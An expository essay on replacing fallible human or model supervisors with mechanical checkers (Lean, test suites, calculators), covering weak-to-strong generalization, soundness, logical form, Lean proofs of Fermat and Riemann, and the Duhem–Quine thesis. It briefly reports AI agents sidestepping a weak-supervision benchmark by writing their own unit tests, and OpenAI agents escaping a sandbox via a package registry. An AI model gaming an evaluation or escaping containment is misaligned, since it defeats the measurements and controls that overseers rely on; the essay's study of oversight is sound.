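# Proof checkers, test suites and simulators as a remedy for fallible supervisors

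## Fallible supervisors, tied hypotheses and mechanical checkers

In supervised learning, a supervisor, either a person or an existing model, answers a set of example questions. A training procedure then adjusts a new model, the learner, until its outputs match these answers, which are called labels. Supervisors make mistakes, and a learner that matches the labels closely enough will reproduce those mistakes. This matters most when the learner is more capable than its supervisor, because nobody is then well placed to notice which labels are wrong.

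For some kinds of work, a program's output can replace the supervisor's label. The program can check a formal proof line by line, run code against tests, or simulate a design and score it. It is debatable whether this removes the problem of supervisor error or only moves it, because every such output depends on further assumptions about the program and the world (a point that goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine).

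### A supervisor who drops the third carry

Suppose a supervisor labels additions of four-digit numbers, working from right to left. She adds the first two carries correctly but forgets the third whenever a sum needs one. Here are four sums with her labels, and a fifth she has not labelled yet.

| Sum | Carries | True sum | Supervisor's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2314 + 4523 | 0 | 6837 | 6837 |
| 3426 + 2157 | 1 | 5583 | 5583 |
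| 1486 + 2357 | 2 | 3843 | 3843 |
| 1867 + 3275 | 3 | 5142 | 4142 |
| 3689 + 2745 | 3 | 6434 | (none yet) |

A learner could interpret these labels in two ways. Under hypothesis T, the correct answer is the true sum, and some labels are mistakes. Under hypothesis S, the correct answer is whatever this supervisor writes. Both hypotheses give the same answers on the first three rows. On the fourth, 4142 is a mistake under T but correct under S. On the fifth, a learner that has adopted T will answer 6434, and one that has adopted S will answer 5434.

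T allows for wrong labels, and once a description of the supervisor's slip is added to it (she drops the third carry), it predicts every label that S predicts. S is still the better imitation, since it matches all four labels where T matches three, and a training procedure that rewards only matches will push the learner towards S. A thousand more three-carry sums from the same supervisor would not separate the two hypotheses, because under T each missing carry would be another slip. A preference for simple rules might still pull the learner towards T, since plain addition is a shorter rule than addition with a forgotten carry, but the labels would not be the source of that preference.

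Two hypotheses are tied when they fit all the available evidence equally well but disagree on some further question. T and S are tied on the four labels but disagree on what to answer when a sum needs three carries.

Each label g is the sum of the right answer f and the supervisor's error e, so adding any quantity h to f and subtracting it from e leaves g unchanged. A label of 4142 could therefore be a right answer of 5142 with an error of −1000, or a right answer of 4142 with no error. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, call this elementary and show that it can reverse a practical decision. They construct two worlds in which two supervisors give identical labels but the true answers differ. A learner trained on the first supervisor's labels has a mean squared error 1 higher than that supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other. The best weights for the two supervisors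 also change, from 5/8 and 3/8 to 3/8 and 5/8. In at least one of these worlds, any procedure with access only to the supervisors' labels, however many, must be wrong at least half the time about whether the training helps. The proof covers squared error and learners that respond linearly to their labels, so it does not transfer directly to a large language model. In their setting, the ambiguity can be resolved with clean labels, which come from a source that does not share the supervisors' errors.

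A calculator is such a source. For 1867 + 3275 it returns 5142, but S requires 4142. If the calculator works and the trainer wants the true sum, this result rules out S and leaves T. The choice of sum matters because the calculator's answer for any of the first three rows would have agreed with both hypotheses.

Philosophers of science call this general problem underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with a shopper who spent ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two, which rules out six oranges but leaves several other combinations possible. Underdetermination is transient if someone could obtain further evidence that would break the tie, such as the shopper's receipt or the calculator, and permanent if no one could. The classic example of the permanent kind is Descartes's demon, who produces all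 the experiences that a real physical world would produce. Philosophers debate how many ties in science are permanent.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately created such a tie in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to judge additions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice. When it contained the name Bob, the models learned to call a result true only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, on Alice's examples alone. In those examples the correct answer always matches the model's output, so, as they point out, the probes could be described as trained to predict either one. On Bob's examples the two differ, and the probes mostly followed the correct answer. Across twelve datasets, including addition, the best method recovered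 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour on questions harder than those in its training set. This is encouraging evidence about what learners pick up when their training data fit two hypotheses. But the researchers could tell which one the probes had learned only because they had the true answers to Bob's questions.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

In December 2023 a team at OpenAI turned the problem of the outclassed supervisor into an experiment. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know what will happen when people have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and they let a small model play the part of the people. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and used it to label fresh examples. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model on those second-hand labels. For comparison they also fine-tuned the large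 model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, is

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

so that 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor and 1 means the bad labels cost it nothing. In a small image-recognition version, the supervisor scored 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, which comes to 7.6/18.3, or about 0.42.

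Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely by task. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered close to none of it. When predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered around a tenth.

How the students handled their supervisors' mistakes is relevant to T and S. Burns and colleagues worried that a student might learn to predict its supervisor, which is hypothesis S. They note that with unlimited data, naive training on weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a recovered gap of zero. They did see some copying, since students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. To their surprise, though, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. They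 did not rely on this result, because future models will probably be much better at predicting people than these students were at predicting small models.

They also varied the kind of error while keeping the overall error rate the same. The student hardly improved on a supervisor that used a subset of the student's own features, because it could reproduce that supervisor's mistakes perfectly, but it did far better than its labels when the errors were introduced by flipping correct labels at random. The forgotten carry looks like the first case, since a model that can add four-digit numbers can presumably also count carries and so learn her mistakes easily.

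Researchers are still discussing why students improve at all. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations: the student has more capacity than the teacher, its training includes stronger regularization (penalties that discourage complicated fits), or training stops before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. All three concern the student or its training rather than the labels, as one would expect if the labels leave hypotheses tied. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites recent theory that students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data permits correction.

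The problem remains open. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that AI agents recovered 0.97 of the performance gap between two small models, while humans tuning earlier methods had recovered 0.23. But one of the agents' leading methods gave no gain beyond noise on a production model.

The same experiment contains an unintended argument for checkers. On a coding task, the agents had to get a strong model to tell correct programs from incorrect ones using only a weak teacher's labels. Some agents wrote unit tests, ran the programs and used the results as labels, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. Wen and colleagues classed this as cheating, rightly given what they were trying to measure, but the tests would have been useful to someone who only wanted correct labels.

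### Three kinds of checker

Ansh, writing on the Alignment Forum, describes two responses to weak supervision. One is to strengthen the supervisor, for instance with AI assistance, and the other is to get the learner to generalize well from poor labels. He also suggests training models on difficult subjects where people can already evaluate answers well, in the hope that what they learn carries over to subjects where people cannot. In some subjects, reliable evaluation is possible with a checker, a program that accepts or rejects an answer by a fixed procedure rather than by human-like judgment.

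A proof checker takes a theorem and a proof, both written in the same formal language. It checks each step of the proof against a fixed set of inference rules, and it accepts if every step follows and the last one yields the theorem. The proof serves as a certificate, which is an object that a checker can examine in finitely many steps to establish a claim. If the checker rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true.

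A test suite runs a program on inputs fixed in advance, compares each output with the expected one, and returns a pass or a fail for each test. Usually the program passes overall only if it passes every test. With the five sums in the table as inputs and their correct answers as expected outputs, a program that drops the third carry would pass three tests and fail two.

A simulator takes a design or plan, such as a wing shape or a sequence of robot commands, and computes how a modelled system would behave. A scoring rule then turns that behaviour into a number. To use the simulator as a checker, one sets a threshold and accepts whatever scores above it.

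Each of these checkers needs a specification, a formal statement of what an answer must satisfy. The specification is the theorem statement for a proof checker, the set of tests for a test suite, the scoring rule for a simulator, and the equation a + b = c for the calculator.

### Soundness, completeness and the learned judge

A checker can accept a wrong answer, which is a false acceptance, or reject a right one, which is a false rejection. Let C be 1 if an answer satisfies the specification and 0 if not, and let V be 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. The checker is sound if C = 0 always implies V = 0, and complete if C = 1 always implies V = 1.

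An arithmetic checker can be sound or complete without being both. A program that tests only the last digit of a proposed sum is complete because it never rejects a correct sum, but it is unsound because it accepts 4142 for 1867 + 3275. A program that accepts only the exact string "5,142" for that sum is sound but incomplete, since it accepts no wrong answers but also rejects "5142".

Soundness is relative to the specification. If the specification had required only a correct last digit, the last-digit program would have been sound, even though 4142 would still have been the wrong sum. So a checker can accept a wrong answer either because it doesn't follow its specification or because the specification doesn't match what its author meant.

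Many systems that judge answers are not checkers in this sense. They include reward models, which are networks trained, usually on human comparisons, to predict which answer people would prefer, and language models prompted to act as judges. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used both a learned judge and a mechanical checker. A fixed grader built on SymPy, a computer-algebra library, compared final answers to school mathematics problems with the known answers. A separate language model, the verifier, learned to estimate whether a written solution was correct, while another model was trained to produce wrong solutions that would fool it. The learned verifier could not be perfectly sound and complete, so Kirchner and colleagues relaxed both requirements, asking that it accept most correct solutions and seldom accept an incorrect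 one from a limited range of attacks.

A checker and a trained judge with frozen weights both follow a fixed procedure. The difference is that someone can write down the condition every answer accepted by the checker should meet, then ask whether the program enforces it. A learned judge has only its training examples and whatever it generalized from them, so it is in the same position as the supervisor with her carries. It may have learned which answers are right, or which answers its raters tended to approve.

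Individual learned judges can also be quite inaccurate. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, in *Weaver*, ran more than thirty reward models and language-model judges on a set of PhD-level science questions, and their individual accuracy ranged from 43% to 62%. Pooling helped a great deal. When more than twenty judges agreed, their shared verdict was right 91% of the time. But pooling helps only against errors that differ from judge to judge. Ten judges who all drop the third carry will agree on 4142. Li and Cai prove a general version of this for their setting, where disagreement among supervisors reveals how their errors differ but not the error they share.

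## The argument that a checker escapes the supervisor's errors

Ten judges who all drop the third carry can outvote a correct answer, but their votes have no effect on what a calculator returns. The case for replacing a supervisor with a checker starts from this difference and needs four premises:

1. T and S disagree on some question that the checker can decide.
2. The checker's verdict does not depend on what the supervisor believes about the answer.
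3. The checker accepts only correct answers.
4. What it checks is the question at issue.

If all four hold, the checker's verdict favours T or S on grounds that the labels could not provide. They hold when a working calculator checks 1867 + 3275 for a trainer who wants the true sum. But the conclusion concerns only that sum, and anyone who extends it to other sums is generalizing.

### What supports each premise, and what would make it false

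A trainer can often make premise 1 true by choosing the question, here a sum with three carries. She only needs to suspect where the supervisor goes wrong, not know the answer beforehand. The premise is false if the supervisor errs only on questions the checker can't settle, such as which of two condolence letters is kinder. It can also fail on a formal question. A proof checker can accept or reject any candidate proof, but it can't settle the theorem and break the tie until someone supplies a valid proof of the theorem or of its negation.

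One way to test premise 2 is to ask whether the calculator's output would change if the supervisor's belief did. If she came to believe that 1867 + 3275 is 5000, her label would change, and so might the output of a reward model trained on her labels, but the calculator would still return 5142. The people who wrote the calculator's software may have made mistakes, but it would repeat her answer only if their mistakes matched hers.

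A similar worry is that using a program to check a language model's work is circular. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* discusses this worry for Lean, a programming language in which people write proofs for a computer to check. But Lean's checker applies fixed logical rules, whereas a language model is statistical. Programmers have also written versions of the checker in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

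Premise 2 is false when the supervisor's beliefs get into the specification. If she works out a test suite's expected outputs by hand, she will enter 4142 for the fourth sum, and the suite will fail every program that adds correctly.

Premise 3 is that the checker is sound, meaning that every answer it accepts is right. This doesn't rule out its rejecting right answers too. If the calculator were sound but incomplete in this way, its rejection of 4142 would not refute S. Its acceptance of 5142 would still refute S, because a sum has only one right answer.

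The best argument that a proof assistant is sound is that its critical part has so little to do. In Lean, a large and extensible layer of software translates what people or models write into a minimal formal language, and a small program, the kernel, checks the result step by step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can check whether the accounts balance without knowing the business. If the large layer builds a faulty proof, a sound kernel rejects it. Premise 3 is false if the kernel has a bug that lets a faulty proof through, and Lean's developers have had to fix such bugs. An author can also add an axiom to a proof, and the kernel's acceptance then shows only that the theorem is true if the axiom is.

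Premise 4 connects the specification to what the trainer wanted to know. It is easiest to defend when someone other than the answer's author wrote the specification before the answer arrived. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis sixteen months before anyone produced a Lean proof of it. The premise is false if the formal statement differs in meaning from the informal claim. It can also be false when the trainer wants to know something other than the correct answer. For example, someone auditing the supervisor wants to know what she would write for 3689 + 2745, but a calculator gives only the correct sum.

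### Why checking can be easier than finding

Checking an answer often takes much less skill than producing it. Otherwise the argument would be of little practical use, because the supervisor is in trouble precisely when the learner is more capable than she is. To factor 8051 by trial division, one tries the primes in order until the twenty-third, 83, divides it. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication and no knowledge of how the factors were found.

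Proofs written for people are much harder to check, because they leave out steps that the reader has to fill in. Xataka describes the proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, that Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99% sure it was correct. After Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, several mathematicians checked it for two months before a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

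A formal proof spells out every step, so checking it takes patience but no insight. For most of the history of proof assistants, writing one took a great deal of work. Hales announced a project to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014.

### One witness or every case

How much a checker helps also depends on the logical form of the claim. In the November preprint *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, Kang and Kim (2026) explain this using a relation R(a, w) between a problem a and a candidate answer w, which a program can decide in finitely many steps.

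- A Σ1 (sigma-one) statement has the form ∃w R(a, w): some w passes the check.
- A Π1 (pi-one) statement has the form ∀w R(a, w): every w passes the check.

A single w that passes the check, called a witness, is enough to prove a Σ1 statement. "This theorem has a proof" is Σ1, and the proof is its witness. "Some input breaks this program" is also Σ1, and an attacker who finds such an input has proved it.

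"No input breaks this program" is a Π1 claim. Each test covers only one input, so when there are infinitely many inputs, only a proof can establish the claim. When the inputs are few enough, a computer can test them all. For example, it could run all 81 million possible inputs to a program that adds two four-digit numbers. Kang and Kim count such a check as a proof, because the tester knows that the list is complete, but they add that it is rarely practical for real systems. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, which is too many to check when n is in the billions.

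A finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs by means of an invariant, a property that holds at the start and survives every step. Take column addition of numbers of any length. After k columns, let A and B be the numbers formed by the last k digits of the two inputs, D the number formed by the digits written so far, and c the carry. The invariant is

D + c·10ᵏ = A + B.

Let A and B be the numbers formed by the last k digits of the two numbers being added. In correct column addition, the digits written after k columns, plus the carry times 10^k, equal A + B. This holds at k = 0, where everything is zero. If it holds after k columns, and the next digits and the carry are added correctly to give a new digit and a new carry, it holds after k + 1. It therefore holds after the last column, so the result is the true sum for every pair of numbers. The supervisor's method breaks this equality.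 After three columns of 1867 + 3275, she has written 142 and dropped the carry, but A + B is 867 + 275 = 1142.

Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates both forms. The theorem is that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. This is a Π1 statement, so trying numbers will never establish it. But "Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof" is Σ1. If someone finds a proof, a checker can therefore help with a claim about infinitely many cases without examining any of them. Not every true Π1 statement has a proof in a given formal theory. Kang and Kim warn that even when a proof exists, its value depends on further conditions, such as the soundness of the checker.

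### What a better proposer changes

Kang and Kim describe current AI systems for coding and proving as a loop in which a statistical model, the proposer, suggests candidates and a checker tests each one. They prove that no proposer, however good, can extend the range of questions the checker can settle, and they call this result proposer independence.

Let Y be the set of problems a that have an answer, meaning that some w satisfies R(a, w). The proposer is a computable function π, and π(a, k) is its k-th candidate for a. A computable function b sets the budget, where b(a) is the maximum number of candidates tried on a. The procedure H tests the candidates in order. It returns "yes" at the first success and "no" if the budget runs out.

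H always halts, and its "yes" is always correct because the candidate that passed is a witness. But if no program can decide membership in Y, then H returns "no" on infinitely many problems that do have an answer. If it made only finitely many such mistakes, someone could list those problems in a table and amend H to return "yes" on them. The amended program would be right about every problem, so it would decide membership in Y, which contradicts the assumption.

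Removing the budget avoids the wrong "no" if the proposer eventually lists every possible candidate, but the procedure then runs forever on a problem that has no answer.

The only properties of π that the proof uses are that it is computable and always returns a candidate, so the proof applies equally to a program that lists all candidates in order and to a model trained on every proof ever written. The assumption that Y is undecidable is realistic. It holds for the set of theorems of any consistent theory that has an explicit list of axioms and includes basic arithmetic, a result that goes back to Alonzo Church in 1936. It also holds, under mild conditions, for the set of programs that some input can break.

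This mostly supports the argument about supervisors. Suppose a learner has adopted S and proposes 5434 for 3689 + 2745. The calculator rejects it, and the learner can try again until it reaches 6434. Bad labels may lead the learner to propose more wrong answers, but they do not change what the checker accepts. But a run of rejected proofs looks the same whether no proof exists or the proposer has not found one yet, so it does not show which is true.

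The proposition is less pessimistic than it can sound, because a procedure that is wrong about infinitely many problems may still be right about every problem anyone poses. Kang and Kim accept that a better proposer answers more problems within a given budget, and this can be decisive in practice.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its language model Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been working on a Lean version since 2024, and people expected the job to take years. Dozens of Claude agents completed the proof between 7 and 17 August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives its size as 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, including about 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate. The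 proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean.

The proof follows other mathematicians' published simplification of Wiles's argument and reuses some files from Buzzard's project. During the run, people commented on priorities and offered encouragement. They wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal.

One agent based a step on a false claim about the coefficients of certain series, which another agent corrected. Agents also wrote several false intermediate statements, which their reviewers caught early. Such errors waste time, but they can't invalidate the final proof, because a sound kernel will not accept a proof of a false statement. An intermediate statement that is true but differs from what its author meant may not help to prove the goal, but it can't make the proof wrong. Only the goal has to mean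 what its readers take it to mean. A program called comparator confirmed that the goal matches Mathlib's own statement of the theorem, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard compiled the code himself and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. Mathematicians had accepted the theorem since 1995, so the checker did not settle a dispute about whether it is true. The result isn't a severe test of the checker's soundness either, because an unsound checker might also have accepted a proof of a true theorem. But producing a proof that a computer could check, which had looked like years of expert work, took eleven days and about six billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models produce text).

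### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis is a better test of the argument because it has no known proof to compare with the checker's result. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, occur only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2.

In August 2026 Anthropic described an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. A second attempt didn't prove the hypothesis either, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line (real part 1/2) from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a full proof.

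On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a full proof he had developed with Claude. The search had taken them about six weeks. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, in 175,187 files according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). No human could check that much code by reading it, and Alpöge himself did not yet understand all the arguments.

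Checking took about a day. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. The certification answers four questions that Buzzard had published nine days earlier for any claim that Lean has checked a proof. These questions bear on premises 3 and 4.

| Buzzard's question | What the communities reported | Premise it supports |
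|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. | 4: the right question |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. | 3: soundness |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's statement. | 4: the right question |
| Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof. | 3: soundness |

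Two of those checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Xataka reported that another, nanoda, finished in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. All of them checked an inert export of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not have affected.

Premise 2 holds unusually well here. Alpöge works for the company that built Claude, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that his announcement came in the week the company went public. A sceptic could reasonably have discounted his opinion and Claude's, but the checkers' verdict depended on neither, and outsiders could run the checks themselves. A referee's label would also have been worth little, since no referee could have read the code. The case is about as close as a real one comes to the argument's conclusion, a verdict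 on grounds that no label could have supplied.

Later work has strengthened the result. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof, of about 300,000 and 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the smaller version the next day and that the software found no errors. As of 1 December, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported technical and terminological objections but no documented error that would overturn the proof.

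The same article reports that Axiom Math announced on 29 November that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. The Lean code compiles, but it takes three outside results as axioms, and someone still has to confirm that these match the theorems the code cites. Until then, Lean's acceptance of the code shows only that the extension follows from the axioms as written.

Explanations for human readers lag behind the code. Two AI-assisted expositions run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages, and people have not independently reviewed either in full. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, gives a short derivation that explicitly leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, has said that no human yet fully understands the proof.

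The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided by 2 December whether to award the prize to Alpöge. Its rules require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

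## Duhem's and Quine's arguments applied to a checker's verdict

Anyone who concludes from Lean's verdict that the Riemann Hypothesis is true also assumes that the checkers have no relevant bug, that Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly, and that the computers ran the software as written. These are auxiliary assumptions, which are claims other than the one being tested that must be true for a result to bear on it. Physicists have the same difficulty with their instruments, and the physicist Pierre Duhem gave the standard account of it.

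### Duhem on failed predictions

Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his 1906 book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, argued that physicists can never test a hypothesis by itself. To get a prediction out of it, they have to add other theories, including the theories behind their instruments. Let H be the hypothesis, A the auxiliary assumptions taken together, and O the predicted observation. A failed prediction then has this form:

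(H ∧ A) → O

¬O

therefore ¬(H ∧ A)

It follows that H or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions in A is false, and logic alone does not settle which.

One of Duhem's examples is Newton's theory that light consists of particles. Together with assumptions about the forces acting on the particles, it implies that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that light is slower in water. François Arago, who had proposed the experiment, thought such a result would refute the particle hypothesis. Duhem argued that it counted only against Newton's system as a whole, and that physicists who cared enough could probably have kept the particle hypothesis and changed another part of the system.

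Astronomers have faced this choice. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, compares two planets that strayed from the orbits predicted by Newton's laws, in ways that looked much alike before they were explained. For Uranus, Adams and Leverrier kept the laws and dropped the assumption that there were no further planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Leverrier tried the same approach with Mercury and proposed a planet called Vulcan, but nobody could find it, and this time the laws were wrong. Mercury's discrepancy was tiny, about 41 seconds of arc per century, and Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted 42.89 seconds, within the measurement's margin of error.

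### Quine's extension and Grünbaum's objection

Duhem limited his argument to physics and sciences that borrow its instruments. According to Gillies, he thought common sense guaranteed the axioms of Euclid's geometry and that Aristotle had stated the laws of deduction for all time. W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), which credits Duhem in a note, argues that all beliefs, including those of mathematics and logic, face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". Quine pointed out that people had already proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement or its negation is true, to simplify quantum mechanics.

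This extension matters for proof checkers because the rules in a kernel are rules of logic. Lean's standard axioms imply the law of excluded middle. A mathematician who rejects that law, as L. E. J. Brouwer did, could agree that the kernel worked correctly and still not accept a proof that used the law.

Quine also wrote that the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science. Gillies thinks this goes too far. Adams and Leverrier needed many assumptions to predict the orbit of Uranus, but not the assumption that bees collect nectar to make honey. Similarly, a calculator's output for 1867 + 3275 depends on its software and circuits, and a list of what could have gone wrong would be long but would leave out most of human knowledge.

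The weak thesis is that when a prediction fails, logic does not determine which assumption is wrong. The strong thesis is that any hypothesis can be saved from any result by changing other assumptions. Quine seems to assert the strong thesis when he writes that "any statement can be held true come what may". Ariew (1984), in *The Duhem Thesis*, argues that Duhem held only the weak one. Duhem described a cautious scientist who patches the auxiliary assumptions and a bold one who replaces the fundamental theory, but he wrote about what follows if both succeed and did not claim that they would.

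The best-known objection to the strong thesis comes from Grünbaum (1959), in *The Duhemian Argument*. Giving up the auxiliary assumptions A is easy, but it does not save the hypothesis H. A defender of H must also find, in each case, a nontrivial new set of auxiliary assumptions that, together with H, implies what actually happened. Logic does not guarantee that such a set exists. Grünbaum also argued that the strong thesis is false, using the testing of physical geometry as a counterexample.

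Sometimes a defender can produce the kind of replacement assumption that Grünbaum requires. Duhem describes an experiment by Otto Wiener that seemed to refute Franz Neumann's hypothesis about the direction in which polarized light vibrates. The hypothesis led Wiener to expect alternating light and dark bands, and none appeared. But the prediction also assumed that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis would fit the result if brightness depended on potential energy instead. This example shows only that the strong thesis holds for some hypotheses.

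Ariew accepts that the objection may work against Quine but thinks it does not apply to Duhem, who never claimed that a replacement would always be available. Quine later wrote to Grünbaum that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial". *The Philosophical Significance of Quine's D-Thesis*, however, argues that the thesis can survive Grünbaum's criticisms.

The calculator example illustrates Grünbaum's requirement. Suppose someone insists that 1867 + 3275 is 4142, although the calculator gives 5142. They need to propose a fault that produces exactly 5142, such as one that adds 1000 to any sum with three carries. Just saying that the calculator is broken is not enough, because a broken calculator could show anything. The same calculator gives 1867 for 5142 − 3275, so it would also need a matching fault in subtraction, and anyone who combined piles of 1867 and 3275 beans and counted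 5142 would have to have miscounted by 1000. Quine allowed for people who plead hallucination in such cases. They would not be contradicting themselves, but few trainers would keep the supervisor's labels if defending them required such explanations.

Duhem would have agreed with the trainers. He thought scientists decide where to put the blame by "good sense", judgment that goes beyond logic without being arbitrary. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the particle theory of light by repeatedly adjusting its auxiliary assumptions, but gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem wrote that logic did not force him to, but that holding out longer would have shown a lack of good sense. Gillies thinks this is correct but doesn't solve the problem, since nobody has said what good sense consists of. He adds that Duhem was an exceptional logician but had little good sense as a physicist, rejecting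 atomism, Maxwell's electrodynamics and relativity.

### Rejection and acceptance

Duhem's argument applies directly to a checker's rejection. If the answer is right and the auxiliary assumptions hold, the checker will accept the answer. If the checker rejects the answer, then either the answer is wrong or an auxiliary assumption is false.

A checker's acceptance is also a failed prediction if the hypothesis under test is that the answer is *wrong*. If the answer is wrong and the auxiliary assumptions hold, the checker will reject it. The checker accepts it, so either the answer is right or an auxiliary assumption is false.

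Trusting a rejection requires different assumptions from trusting an acceptance, though. To trust a rejection, one must assume that the checker is complete and that the specification requires nothing beyond what a right answer provides. To trust an acceptance, one must assume that the checker is sound and that the specification excludes every wrong answer. A program that tests only the last digit of a sum is therefore useful when it rejects and nearly useless when it accepts. Lean's acceptances are more trustworthy than its rejections, since it may reject a file containing a good argument because the file was written for an older version of the library.

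A single false assumption can also make a checker wrong both when it accepts and when it rejects. A test suite built on the supervisor's own sums rejects correct programs and accepts one that drops the third carry.

### Four places where a verdict can fail

Kang and Kim list what must still be true after a checker has accepted a proof that a program is safe, if the deployed system is to be safe as well:

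- The checker is sound, so it accepts only genuine proofs in the theory it implements.
- The theory, meaning its axioms and rules of inference, is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the false ones.
- The definitions are adequate, so the formal claim means what its readers think it means.
- The mathematical model fits the deployed system, which can do nothing that the model cannot.

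The proof establishes none of these assumptions, and they are separate from one another. A checker with no bugs might implement an inconsistent theory, and one that implements a consistent theory might still accept something that isn't a proof. Kang and Kim discuss acceptances, but each assumption has a counterpart that matters when a checker rejects.

| Assumption about | An acceptance can mislead if | A rejection can mislead if |
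|---|---|---|
| the checker | it passes something that is not a proof | it fails a genuine proof, perhaps by running out of memory |
| the theory | it is inconsistent | it lacks an axiom that the argument legitimately uses |
| the definitions | the formal claim is weaker than the intended one | the formal claim demands more than the intended one |
| the fit to the world | the real system can do something the model cannot | the model contains a fault that the real system does not have |

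If a consistent theory includes basic arithmetic, any claim it proves of the form "every case passes the check" is true, provided each check is a finite calculation. Fermat's Last Theorem is such a claim. If it were false, there would be particular positive integers a, b and c, and some n above 2, with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The theory could prove this equation, because it can prove the result of any finite calculation. If it also proved Fermat's Last Theorem, it would be inconsistent. A consistent theory can still prove false claims that have a more complicated logical form. For those claims, the theory has to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths.

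Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with an explicit list of axioms and enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory may be able to prove it, but then the stronger theory's consistency is in question. Kang and Kim still think the exchange is worthwhile. Each new program requires a new safety claim, but every proof in a theory depends on the same consistency claim, and logicians have been studying such claims for a century.

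Soundness and consistency are claims about infinitely many cases, so no list of successful checks can establish them. The adequacy of the definitions and their fit to the world are different, because judging them means comparing something formal with an intention or a physical system. Kang and Kim say that a proof about the zeta function raises no question of fit, because nobody deploys the zeta function. Errors of fit are especially dangerous in security work, where an adversary is looking for them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a tested sandbox through a package registry that could do more than the testers had allowed for.

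Duhem compared a physicist with a faulty theory to a doctor, who has to work out from the symptoms of the whole body which organ is diseased. A watchmaker has an easier job because he can take the watch apart and examine each wheel. A proof checker is partly like a watch, because someone can run the same exported proof through a second kernel and keep everything else fixed. If the two kernels are meant to implement the same theory but disagree about the proof, the fault lies in one of the kernels or the machines running them, because the proof and its definitions are the same in both runs. People can also read the definitions without running any software. These tests narrow down where the fault could be, but they have auxiliary assumptions of their own, since two kernels that agree might share a bug, so the weak thesis still applies.

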